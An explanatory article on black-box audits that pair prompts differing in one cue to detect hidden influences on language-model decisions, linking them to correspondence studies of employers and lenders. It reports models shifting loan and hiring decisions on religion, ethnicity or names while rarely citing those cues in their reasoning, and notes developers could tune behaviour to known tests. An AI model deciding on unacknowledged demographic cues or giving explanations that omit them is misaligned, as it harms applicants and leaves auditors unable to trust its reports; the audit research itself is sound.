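# Black-box statistical audits for hidden sensitivity to prompt features

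## What a black-box test for hidden influence asks

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Organisations increasingly use these models for decisions about people, such as which job candidates to interview. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, reads like an account of how the model reached its decision, but sometimes a feature of the prompt changes the decision without appearing in that account.

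A black-box audit looks for hidden influences using only a system's inputs and outputs. The auditor changes one feature of the prompt, called the cue, keeps everything else the same, and compares the system's decisions. The cue may be an applicant's name, a casual writing tone, or a remark in an exam question that a professor favours answer B.

### A thousand loan files

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor submits 1,000 loan files to it. Each file goes in twice, once with a sentence naming the applicant's religion and once without that sentence. The two versions make a matched pair. The invented results look like this:

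| Files | Decision with the sentence | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | approve | refuse |
| 15 | refuse | approve |
| 940 | same in both versions | same in both versions |

Sixty of the 1,000 pairs are discordant, meaning that their two versions received different decisions, so the flip rate is 6%. The signed gap is the approval rate with the sentence minus the approval rate without it. The 940 concordant pairs add equally to both rates, so only the discordant pairs affect the gap. Of these, 45 were approved only with the sentence and 15 only without it, which gives a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of files that name a religion.

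If the 60 discordant files had split 30 to 30, the flip rate would still be 6%, but the gap would be zero. That could happen because the sentence helped some applicants and hurt as many others, or by chance, because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a specification for model interfaces, allows values from 0 to 2, and higher values make the output more random.

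So an auditor also needs the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its decision when given the same file again. With a noise floor of 5%, most of the 60 flips would probably have occurred without any mention of religion. Random flips tend to go both ways about equally, so they raise the flip rate but on average add nothing to the signed gap. Because some flips are random, a single flipped file proves very little, even if the two answers look strikingly different.

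A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the cue made no difference. If religion played no part, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would turn up in well under one audit in a thousand. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the cue has no effect. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. For the loan files, the interval is roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the starting assumption of no effect to a legal presumption, where the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to overturn it.

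In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (released in May 2025) 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in versions that differed in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about one in a million. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion as a factor.

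### Influence, acknowledgment and wrongness

An audit of this kind involves three separate questions: whether the cue influences the model's decisions, whether the model acknowledges the cue, and whether the influence is wrong. The auditor answers the first by comparing the paired decisions. To answer the second, the auditor has to read what the model wrote and check whether it cites the cue as a reason, either in its reasoning or in its answer. Scoring thousands of such texts reliably is a separate problem. Counting decisions and reading texts can't settle whether the influence is wrong.

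An influence can be hidden or open, and either kind can be acceptable or unacceptable. In their hiring tests, Arcuschin and colleagues found models whose decisions shifted with how close the candidate lived to the job. The models discussed that distance openly, so the influence was not hidden. If a model refused a loan and gave the applicant's religion as its reason, it would also be open about the influence, but most people would think the refusal wrong.

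The religion result for Claude Sonnet 4 is a case of hidden influence, in which a cue shifts a model's decisions but the model rarely acknowledges the cue when its decision changes. In one pair that Arcuschin and colleagues print, the model called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version, but judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. It did not mention religion in either justification.

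A model can also mention a cue that has no effect. If the lender's model remarked on religion in every file, but its decisions split 30 to 30 with no more flips than the noise floor, the remark would have no bearing on those decisions. xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that applicants' demographic details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That may have been true, but only a comparison of decisions can test it.

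An influence can be hidden and still legitimate. A lending model might mark down applicants because they missed several payments, but cite only "the overall risk profile" when it refuses them. Few lenders would object to the decision itself. Legitimacy can be harder to judge in real cases. Alibaba's QwQ-32B chose candidates for interview 4 percentage points more often when the résumé included Spanish, although the job description did not ask for languages. It cited Spanish in only 11.8% of the cases where its inclusion changed the decision. An employer might well value a second language, but a follow-up check by Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that the preference had an ethnic or cultural component beyond a general preference for multilingual candidates.

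Much of the confusion in this field comes from two uses of the word "bias". Its descriptive sense is a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, while its normative sense is unfairness or discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues use the descriptive sense and treat the biases they detect as candidates for further scrutiny. In this sense, the 3-point gap in the loan files is a bias whichever group it favours. Calling it unfair requires a further argument about what a lender may consider. For religion that argument is short, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders in the United States to discriminate on that ground. It would be much longer for formal writing, which raised approval rates in two of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested.

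The word "hidden" suggests intent, but a black-box audit cannot show whether a model is concealing anything. If an explanation leaves out a factor that moved the decision, oversight is weaker either way. The audit measures whether the text gives the cue as a reason. This is more modest than measuring faithfulness, which is whether a chain of thought accurately reflects the factors that drove the output.

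### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and analyse the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also retrain the system and inspect all of it, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt). Grey-box access lies in between. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation and training data.

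In this scheme, the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs already count as grey-box. In a looser usage, convenient for language models, "black-box" covers anything a provider's ordinary interface returns, including these probabilities. They are valuable to an auditor because they can show changes too small to alter the most likely decision. If a sentence about religion lowers the probability of approval from 0.70 to 0.62, the most likely decision is still "approve", and a single yes-or-no answer usually won't reveal the change.

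Providers have been narrowing this kind of access. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature setting either. Auditors of these models cannot turn the randomness down, so they have to estimate it by running the same prompts repeatedly.

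Access to the reasoning text varies even more. Anyone can run an open-weight model and read its full chain of thought, but the large closed providers withhold it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return no reasoning text at all unless customers ask for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request. This matters for the question of acknowledgment because a reason missing from a summary may have been present in the original.

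It is easiest to see how much an auditor loses by reading only the answer in open-weight models, where the reasoning is also available. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 of these models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, and collected 10,506 responses in which the model chose the hinted option. Words relating to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of these responses, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in the reasoning in 93% of cases and in the answer in none.

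These figures are rough. Young searched for keywords like "professor" and "expert", which can miss paraphrases and catch passing mentions that give no reason. Young counted the model as following a hint whenever its answer matched the hint's target, so the total may include questions the model would have got wrong in the same way without the hint. Still, the choice of keywords can't easily explain a difference as wide as the one in GPT-OSS-120B, because Young used the same list for both texts.

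### Why audit from the outside

Black-box testing is often the only option, because the developers of many leading models keep the weights private and much of the demand for audits comes from people who do not work for those developers. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors drawn from an organisation's own staff, external auditors it hires, and third-party auditors it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups. A newspaper cannot demand a model's weights, but it can send 1,000 pairs of loan files to a public interface.

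Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have, because the auditor is then unambiguously observing the behaviour of the system in question. They add that the method exposes no trade secrets, works the same way on any model, and still works if the developer changes how the model is trained. It also lets auditors test hypothetical cases before anyone deploys the system.

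Casper and colleagues are much less satisfied with black-box evidence. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on it without fixing the underlying fault. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for audits, adds that low access is itself a major cause of disputes over method. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box evidence will not always be enough. Paired outputs are the most direct evidence available of whether a given cue shifts decisions, because the decisions are themselves outputs. Access to the model's internals helps more with explaining why the shift occurs and with finding cues that nobody thought to test.

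Asking the model to explain its decisions takes less work than any of this, but the explanations are not reliable enough. One loan application in Arcuschin and colleagues' test came from a 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, with a stated income of $156,564. When the file described the applicant as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and refused the loan. When the file described the applicant as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own. A difference in one pair could be chance, but over 1,490 pairs the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the responses where the decision flipped.

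The comparison requires at least two queries per file. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) cites query costs and limits on the rate of requests as reasons why comprehensive audits are often infeasible. It also distinguishes auditing from red teaming, in which testers look for the worst behaviour they can provoke. A red team can succeed by finding one appalling answer, but an auditor wants to know how large an effect is across ordinary cases, and measuring an effect of 3 points in 100 takes a great many files.

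## Correspondence audits of employers and lenders

The matched-pair method comes from field research on employers, landlords and lenders. Earlier work on discrimination compared the pay or hiring of real workers and adjusted for education, experience and anything else the data recorded. Any remaining gap might reflect discrimination or an unrecorded difference between the workers. A correspondence audit avoids this problem by using fictitious applications. Researchers give each application a signal of group membership, such as a name, send it to a real employer and count the replies. Because they assign the names at random, applications under one set of names are on average as good as those under the other.

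The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered US advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They generally sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one distinctively Black name and one white-sounding name in each pair. Neumark (2012) re-analysed their data in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names, and the rate for Black names was about 3 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

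Random assignment makes it hard to explain such a gap by anything except the names. It does not show why employers responded as they did, or which ones were responsible, since four résumés provide very little evidence about any one employer.

### An average gap and a single employer

Kline, Rose and Walters (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022) set out to measure discrimination at individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

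The gap varied widely between firms. After removing variation due to sampling error, Kline and colleagues estimated that the gap's standard deviation across firms was 1.9 points. A firm one standard deviation above the average would have a gap of 4 points, and a firm one standard deviation below it would have almost none. The 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

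On average, men and women were about equally likely to hear back, but the gap between them varied across firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Looking only at the average would suggest that an applicant's sex made no difference.

It is much easier to establish the average than the conduct of one firm, and some rough arithmetic shows why. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its sampling error. With about 41,500 applications under each set of names and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of the overall gap is about 0.3 points, so a gap of 2.1 points is seven times as large as the error. A single firm received only about 770 applications, or 385 under each set of names, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. Luck could easily create or erase an average-sized gap at a firm like that. (This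 treats the applications as independent. Comparing applications to the same job reduces the error somewhat.)

Kline and colleagues nevertheless identified 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, while holding the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries on such a list, to 5%. Their method uses the results from all 108 firms to estimate how common discrimination is. Since most firms appeared to favor the same race, moderate evidence against any one of them carried more weight. A smaller share of firms seemed to discriminate by gender, and the method identified one that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. In their 2021 working paper, Kline and colleagues' best estimates put the racial gap above 2 points at 46 firms, twice as many as they could identify reliably.

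An audit of one language model is like an audit of one firm in this respect, but it can use a much larger sample. Any company would notice 83,000 fictitious applications, whereas an auditor can send that many to a single model and get an estimate as precise as Kline and colleagues' overall average.

### Testing lenders

Lending is harder to audit than hiring because researchers can use fictitious borrowers only in the early stages of a transaction. The studies of US mortgage lenders therefore measure how loan officers respond to an enquiry, but cannot directly measure which borrowers the lender approves.

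Some of these studies used trained testers. In 2000 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent pairs of testers to mortgage lenders in Chicago and Los Angeles for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. One tester in each pair was white and the other was Black or Hispanic. Both posed as first-time buyers with nearly identical finances, and the minority tester was always slightly better qualified. *Mortgage Lending in Chicago and Los Angeles* (Ross, Turner and colleagues, 2005) analysed about 250 of these paired tests. In Chicago, loan officers quoted Hispanic testers loans averaging $16,600 less than those quoted to their white partners. They also discussed fewer loan products with Black and Hispanic testers and gave them less advice on how to qualify.

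For yes-or-no comparisons, Ross and colleagues tested whether the discordant pairs split evenly, as with the 1,000 loan files. They tested six kinds of treatment for each group in each city. Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one positive result by luck. After also allowing for the four samples, they found that two positives out of six were not enough to reject equal treatment. Chicago had four positive results for Black testers and three for Hispanic testers. Los Angeles had one for each group, which was consistent with equal treatment overall, although the shortfall in advice to Black testers about down payments remained significant on its own after correction.

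HUD had reported a significant risk of worse treatment for minorities in both cities in its summary of the same tests, while the headline of its press release (HUD, 2002) was that most people received equal treatment. Both statements can be true, since a minority of lenders can treat people unequally, but only the later analysis accounted for the number of comparisons the researchers had made.

Using people as testers also makes it harder to isolate the effect of race. In two of the four samples, Ross and colleagues found that lenders treated testers of the same race differently from one another. Something else about the testers evidently affected their treatment, and it could also have differed between the white and minority testers.

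Email removes the tester. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, wrote to 5,181 mortgage loan originators, the licensed salespeople who help customers apply for loans. Each received two enquiries a week apart, under names that signalled the sender's race. Some emails gave a high credit score, some a low one and some none. Overall, 68.3% of the emails with white names got a reply within two weeks, compared with 65.7% of those with Black names. For the 3,882 loan officers who heard from one sender of each race, the results were:

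| Loan officer replied to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| both senders | 1,932 | 49.8% |
| neither sender | 632 | 16.3% |
| the white name only | 694 | 17.9% |
| the Black name only | 624 | 16.1% |

In the terms used for the loan files, the flip rate is 34% and the signed gap is 1.8 points. Most of the discordant pairs probably had little to do with race, since a loan officer may simply answer one email and overlook the next. The design included no pair of equivalent senders, so it provides no direct noise floor, but there is a rough substitute. Stating a low credit score made almost no difference to the overall reply rate compared with stating none, and yet loan officers who received one email of each kind answered only one of them 32% of the time. (Some of those pairs also differed in race.)

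The evidence for a gap is weaker than the overall reply rates suggest. The 2.6-point gap in those rates has a p-value of 0.002, but that comes from a one-sided test that mixes comparisons within and between loan officers. The paired comparison gives a p-value of 0.057. Among pairs in the same credit category, the gap is 1.6 points and the p-value is 0.17. The clearest difference is in follow-up emails, which 6.9% of loan officers sent to the white name and 5.2% to the Black name (p = 0.0001).

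Hanson and colleagues also estimated that a Black name had the same effect as a credit score 71 points lower. They compared the overall racial gap with the gap between high and low scores, which were 100 points apart on average, and assumed that replies rise linearly with the score. The same calculation on the paired results gives about 45 points, so the equivalence is only rough.

It is also uncertain how much a missing reply harms the borrower. In *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?*, Hanson, Hawley and Martin compared lenders' behaviour in the email experiment with the loans their customers received. Net differences in replies did not predict whether Black borrowers got a high-cost loan. An audit of a lending model can at least test the recommendation to approve or refuse a loan, which these experiments could not do.

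### The legal use of testers' evidence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, colour, religion or national origin. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer whose decision depends on the race a name suggests has nominally broken this law, even though the applicant does not exist. Who can sue is less clear. Neumark wrote that US courts allow organisations that run such tests to file claims based on the results, but ten years later Kline and colleagues called the standing of these organisations unresolved. Both cite a 1996 document from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the Act. The EEOC can also bring a charge when no victim has come forward.

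Plaintiffs do not need explicit proof of intent, because a court can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment, and very large statistical disparities are sometimes enough for an initial case. But Kline and colleagues doubt that audit statistics alone would be sufficient, and expect them to be more useful for building a case or deciding whom to investigate. The 23 firms on their list accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts lost to Black applicants, so an agency would do well to start with them. An employer could in principle cite a clean audit in its defence, but it would probably need other evidence too.

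The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers how lenders treat enquiries as well as applications, so the behaviour that Ross and colleagues measured would be illegal if race or ethnicity caused it.

### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

All of this assumes that a gap in callbacks between matched applicants is evidence of discrimination. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman challenged that assumption in 1993, in a review of the Urban Institute's employment studies, which had used live testers. Some of their criticisms concerned the testers, who had heard during training about the pervasive problem of discrimination and might unconsciously have acted in ways that confirmed it. Applications on paper avoid that. Their more serious objection applies to paper as well, and it runs as follows:

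1. An employer wants applicants whose productivity clears a certain bar.
2. Productivity depends partly on what the application shows and partly on qualities it does not show.
3. The researcher sets the visible part at the same level for everyone.
4. Employers believe that the unseen part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them.
5. Employers apply the same bar to everyone and attach no penalty to either group.

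Callback rates can still differ. Suppose unseen quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. An applicant needs unseen quality above +1 to get a callback if the researcher sends weak résumés, but only above −1 if the researcher sends strong ones.

| Share who clear the bar | Weak résumés (bar at +1) | Strong résumés (bar at −1) |
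|---|---|---|
| Group A (standard deviation 1) | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Group B (standard deviation 1.5) | 25.2% | 74.8% |

Group B is ahead by about 9 points when the résumés are weak, because more of its members are exceptionally good, and behind by the same amount when the résumés are strong, because more of its members are exceptionally bad. No employer in the example prefers either group, and the sign of the gap depends entirely on which résumés the researcher sent. A study could also miss real discrimination if a difference in spread between the groups offset it.

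The premise about unequal spread is plausible, since early economic models of discrimination were built around it. Researchers also cannot easily tell which column of the table applies to their study, because they rarely know how their résumés compare with those of the real applicants.

The example needs some adjustment for written applications. An employer with two identical résumés cannot see either applicant's hidden qualities, so if all employers followed the same rule, they would always choose the same group. To produce rates like those in the table, Neumark assumes either that hidden qualities matter more at some firms than at others, or that employers guess at them with some error.

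Researchers disagree about what to call the resulting gap. The name changed the employer's decision, so the gap is a bias in the descriptive sense. When an employer judges an individual by the presumed average of a group, economists call it statistical discrimination, and US law forbids it. Neumark argues that inferences about a group's spread are different because the legal literature, as far as Neumark knows, does not treat them as discriminatory, and because the gap they produce is an artefact of giving every applicant a similar résumé. Real applicants vary much more, so the gap in the study would not carry over to them. The legal point seems open to argument, but the point about artefacts holds however one defines discrimination.

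### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different strengths. If unseen qualities vary more in one group, a better résumé should improve that group's chances less, because those qualities matter more relative to the résumé.

If the researcher in the example also sends somewhat better résumés, which lower the bar from +1 to +0.5, the callback rate rises from 15.9% to 30.9% in group A and from 25.2% to 36.9% in group B. Each rate corresponds to a position on the standard bell curve. Group A moves from −1 to −0.5, and group B moves from −0.67 to −0.33. Dividing group A's move by group B's gives 1.5, the ratio of group B's standard deviation to group A's. Multiplying group B's original position of −0.67 by 1.5 gives −1, the same as group A's. The correction therefore attributes the whole gap to the difference in spread and finds no penalty, which is correct in this example.

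In general form, with Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the model is:

- Probability of a callback in group A = Φ(βX − c)
- Probability of a callback in group B = Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ)

Here X is the quality of the résumé, β is the weight employers give it, c is the callback threshold, σ is group B's standard deviation relative to group A's, and γ is the penalty (if negative) that employers attach to group B. At a single level of X, the data can't distinguish a callback gap caused by γ from one caused by σ. With several levels, group A's callbacks identify β and group B's identify β/σ. Dividing the first by the second gives σ, which then makes it possible to solve for γ.

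This works only if β is the same for both groups, which is the identifying assumption. The assumption fails if, for instance, employers discount a good credential when a Black applicant holds it. That would itself be discrimination, but in the data it would look like a wider spread. When résumés vary in several ways, Neumark can partly test the assumption, because if it holds, the ratio of the two groups' estimated effects should be the same for every credential. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, and the method also assumes a normal distribution and a fixed hiring threshold.

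The correction increases the estimated penalty for Black applicants in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data from about 3 points to between 5 and 9, depending on the specification. Black applicants gained less from better résumés, and in the model this implies a wider spread for them. The corrected estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and the difference in spread is not statistically significant. Still, they make it unlikely that the original finding was an artefact of the kind Heckman and Siegelman described, provided that employers value credentials equally in both groups.

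Other studies' findings held up less well after the correction. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, re-analysed ten field experiments from several countries that had varied the quality of applications. All 13 original labour-market estimates showed discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. In a Belgian study, a gap of 8.2 points against Turkish applicants became a statistically insignificant 4.4 points in their favour. In a Malaysian study, a gap of 15.2 points against Malay applicants became 24.4 points in their favour.

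The count of six out of 13 makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because some estimates lost significance without shrinking. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the gap was 7.3 points before the correction and 7.6 after it, but the standard error grew from 0.9 to 7.8. The result is now uncertain, but it doesn't show that employers treated these applicants equally. In the four housing studies, the evidence of discrimination remained after the correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords may learn nearly everything that matters from a rental application, chiefly whether the tenant can pay, and so have little left to guess.

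### What carries over to a language model

Auditing a model avoids the criticisms of testers and some of the compromises of fieldwork. Hanson and colleagues varied the greetings and wording of their emails to avoid making loan officers suspicious, so the two emails in a pair differed in more than the name. A model that receives each file in a fresh session has no record of the other version, so the auditor can keep the rest of the text identical.

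The auditor also writes the model's entire input, unless the model can search the web or consult other records. An employer in a field experiment might look up the applicant or notice something on the résumé that the researcher overlooked. With a model, the auditor can compare the two inputs character by character, and if only the name differs, a gap in the outputs larger than chance would produce must come from the name.

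The model may still use the name to infer information missing from the file. In a Canadian study that Neumark and Rich re-analysed, surveyed employers said they took a foreign name as a sign of possible language problems. A model trained on human writing could have learned the same association. The finding that the name influences the decision would still hold, because such an inference is one way a name can influence it. But the explanation would change, and perhaps also what a developer should do about it.

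Auditors can investigate this by adding the missing information. If a name lowers an applicant's chances because it suggests poor English, the gap should shrink when both versions of the file state that the applicant is fluent. If the gap stays the same, that explanation becomes less likely. The housing results give some reason to expect guesswork to cause less distortion when files contain more information, although Neumark and Rich offer this only as a possibility.

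The objection's point that results depend on the quality of the files carries over most directly to models, and it holds even without any inference about spread. Suppose a name lowers a model's assessment of every applicant by the same small amount. Strong applicants will still pass and weak ones will still fail, so only the decisions near the bar will change. An auditor who sends only excellent applications might find no gap in a model that regularly rejects borderline applicants because of their names.

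Neumark and Rich point out that the bias from unequal spread would disappear if a study's applicants matched the real distribution of applicants. A lender auditing its own model could come close to this by using past applications. An outside auditor who lacks them can run the same pairs at many levels of quality and report the gap at each one, which would have been very expensive with human employers. The results show whether the gap grows, shrinks or changes sign as quality changes. Separating the part of the gap that is a penalty from the part that comes from assumptions about spread still requires Neumark's assumption that a credential counts equally whoever holds it.

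## Choosing the cue and changing nothing else

Researchers use the term "counterfactual edit" for the change that creates a matched pair. If replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" shifts a model's decisions by more than chance would, the change of name caused the shift. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that such a swap tests only whether the model responds to a string of text.

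Most auditors want to make a broader claim, such as that the model is sensitive to race or religion. That claim is justified only if the edited words signal the trait and nothing else that could affect the decision. This condition often fails, because words carry several meanings at once and an edit can change the text in ways the auditor did not intend.

### What a name carries

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers what they inferred from 30 names intended to signal race and gender. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and White-coded names in none. They assumed that people with Hispanic-coded names were born abroad in 95% of ratings, and they found Black-coded names less familiar than the others. Names may also suggest religion, nationality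 and age, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), and *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adds that their signal varies between cultures and over time.

Ten volunteers whom the researchers recruited themselves are a rough guide, and what the model infers matters more in an audit. Morla and colleagues gave four models the same names. One linked Black-coded names to lower status in 93% of ratings and another never did, so the same name can signal class to one model and not to another. Even a clear association, such as a link between a surname and an elite university, does not by itself show that the model will favour that surname in a later decision (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026).

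None of this undermines a finding that a model treats applicants called Jamal worse, since real applicants carry all the associations of their names. But it is a problem for an auditor who attributes the gap to race alone. Morla and colleagues don't interpret any of their results for Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race, because those names signal foreign birth so strongly.

### One name is not a group

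A name can also have quirks of its own, perhaps because the model associates it with a particular celebrity. Suppose an auditor has run so many prompts that sampling error is negligible, and finds these invented approval rates:

| White-sounding name | Approved | Black-sounding name | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | 62% | Jamal | 57% |
| Todd | 57% | DeShawn | 60% |
| Brad | 59% | Tyrone | 61% |
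| Matthew | 58% | Darnell | 58% |
| Average | 59% | Average | 59% |

An auditor who used only the names Greg and Jamal would report a 5-point gap against Black applicants, while one who used only Todd and Tyrone would report a 4-point gap in their favour. With another million prompts using Greg and Jamal, the first auditor could measure the 5-point gap more precisely, but still couldn't tell how much of it is due to race rather than to those particular names, because every White applicant in that audit is called Greg and every Black applicant is called Jamal.

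The observed gap is the sum of the true difference between the groups, a difference due to the particular names chosen, and sampling error. Extra prompts reduce only the sampling error. If approval rates within each group have a standard deviation of s across names, and the auditor picks k names per group at random, the choice of names adds a standard error of s√(2/k). With s at 2 points, roughly its value in the table, this standard error is 2.8 points for one name per group, 1.3 for five and 0.4 for forty.

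Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. They compared seven groups with white men, whom they called either Greg Baker or Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker's but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the model would have seemed to rate the other groups' pain slightly higher, even though nearly all of that small difference came from his name.

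The remedy is to treat names as a sample. The auditor uses several names per group, averages the decisions for each name, and compares those averages, so the number of names limits the precision. A regression with a separate random term for each name does much the same. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used such a model with five names for each combination of race and gender, and repeated the analysis leaving out each name in turn.

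A large number of prompts can obscure how few names an audit tests. The audit in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) made 5,400 calls in each run of a model but used only three names for each combination of gender and origin, which the paper lists as a limitation. By contrast, the experiment in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) drew on 40 names for each of five ethnic groups.

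Using more names averages out the quirks of individual names but doesn't remove the associations they share. If a model associates most Black-sounding names with lower status, race and status will be confounded with 200 names just as they are with five. To separate them, the auditor can either use names matched on perceived status or state the missing information in both versions of the file, as in the fluency example for foreign names.

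### Different cues for the same group

An audit can signal race with an explicit label such as "Black man" instead of a name. The label is clearer, but it may prompt a model to answer more carefully than it otherwise would. Some evidence fits that idea. When a name replaced an explicit label in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models' decisions became less favourable on balance to the people described. Young and Matthews found six differences that survived correction within a single model, all with explicit labels and in favour of Black patients. However, one of the six was almost as large with names, though it did not survive correction in that case.

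Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, made the most thorough comparison of cues. They started from 501 questions about health, salaries and legal rights, and recombined the symptoms, jobs, legal situations and cities to make 14,440 prompts. One asks whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. They chose questions for which the right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. They then signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, in four ways:

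- a first name in a line of stored memory, from three separate lists with 50 names for each combination of race and gender
- an explicit label in the same kind of line, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a member of the group, from one of two datasets
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English (AAVE)

This produced 14.8 million prompts, which they used to test Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B, the open-source OLMo2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

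For every prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved the answer from its level without any cue. They then calculated how closely these shifts agreed across prompts. A correlation of 1 means that two cues produced the same pattern of shifts, and 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. For race, the averages were approximately:

| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
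| Different sets of conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.49 |
| Same kind of cue, Black and White versions | 0.98 |

The way a prompt signalled race therefore affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. Part of this is unsurprising, because the Black and White versions of a name cue use the same memory line, so any effect of that line appears in both.

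The disagreement also changed the conclusions. An audit with one cue can find that a model favours one group, favours the other, or treats them alike. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues identified the conclusion that most cues supported and counted how often a single cue led to a different one. The count was 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4%) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6%).

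The count includes cases where one cue showed a gap and the majority showed none, so Tonneau and colleagues overstate the result when they describe these as cases where a one-cue audit would get the direction wrong. Still, in eight of the nine combinations, for race and for gender alike, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap.

The majority is also an imperfect standard. Three of the seven or eight cues in each combination were lists of names that behaved almost identically, which shifts the majority result towards the result for names and may help explain why names seldom disagreed with it. Most of the gaps were also small. The ratio of Black to White outcomes was always between 0.92 and 1.08, and with this many prompts even a tiny gap can count as a difference.

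One reason different cues gave different results is that the models did not always recognise them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified 99.3% of users with an explicit Black label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a Black-coded first name, depending on the list. The models that Morla and colleagues tested had recognised race from every name, but they were given only first names with surnames. If an audit with names finds no gap, the model may not have recognised the cue.

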